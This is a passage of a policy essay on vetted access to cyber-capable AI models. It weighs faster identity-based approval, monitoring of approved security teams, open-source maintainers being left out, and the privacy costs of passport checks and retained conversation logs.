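OpenAI admitted people to its cyber programme much faster than it had approved GPT-3 applications. An identity company can check every applicant's passport in the same way, whereas a reviewer had to understand each new product. One approval also covers all of an organisation's permitted work, so the lab doesn't need to review each new tool the customer writes.

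Vetted access makes later monitoring more important. In 2021, a reviewer could require a summarising tool to accept only 150 tokens, but an approved security team can ask for thousands of different things, and a lab can't list them all in advance. The lab has to notice if the team starts attacking a system it has no permission to test, and that may be hard to tell from the requests.

The consequences of a vetting mistake have also changed since 2020. A developer whom OpenAI wrongly rejected then could not launch a product, while a security tester it wrongly rejects now can still use the public models, although they may block her work. Wrongly approving someone is now much more dangerous. GPT-3 could help a person write spam, but a recent model without its usual limits could help them break into a hospital's computer systems.

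### Who benefits and who is left out

Labs argue that they should equip defenders before attackers get equally capable models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before attackers catch up a "defender's window". Open-weight models trail hosted ones in cybersecurity by roughly half a year, which gives the argument some support. Mozilla has already shipped fixes for many of the flaws researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

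Vetted access first benefits the organisations the labs approve. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that companies with large security budgets get a head start, while the open-source projects they depend on lack such budgets. An independent maintainer may then receive many reports from other people's AI tools without having the same tools to deal with them.

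The labs have tried to answer this objection. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and later created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI is running a pilot that combines Daybreak access with training for local governments and water utilities.

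O'Shei's objection still applies to OpenAI's newest models. Only Red customers get fewer refusals of security requests from GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't normally apply for Red. A large company can get looser safeguards on the latest model, but a maintainer working alone can normally get them only on an older one.

Some of the requirements favour established firms, even when a lab doesn't intend it. A company with a security department probably already has single sign-on, managed devices and an annual audit, but a three-person firm would have to buy or build much of this. A testing firm has a better chance of getting access if it was recently credited with finding a flaw, which would be easier to do with access. Anthropic's alternative route for smaller firms reduces this problem but still excludes a business that opened six months ago.

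These burdens are easier to justify in the higher tiers, where one compromised account could do a lot of damage, than for someone who only wants to confirm a flaw in her own code.

#### Privacy

Applicants give up some privacy to get access. An independent researcher who publishes under a pseudonym has to show a lab her passport, and possibly her face. The lab then keeps a record of her work, which may describe unfixed security flaws. Someone who stole those records could learn how to break into many organisations.

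The lab has a good reason to keep users' conversations, because with its usual filters relaxed, they may be its best chance of spotting a dishonest employee or a hijacked account. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the danger of holding it all in one place. Large organisations seem likely to benefit most, since individuals rarely run such systems.

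Labs could base identity checks on the proposal that universities vouch for AI safety researchers. An open-source foundation could confirm to a lab that someone maintains a project without revealing the maintainer's legal name. The foundation would have to know the maintainer's identity and be accountable for its own mistakes. A lab might reasonably accept the foundation's confirmation for defensive work but not for writing exploits.
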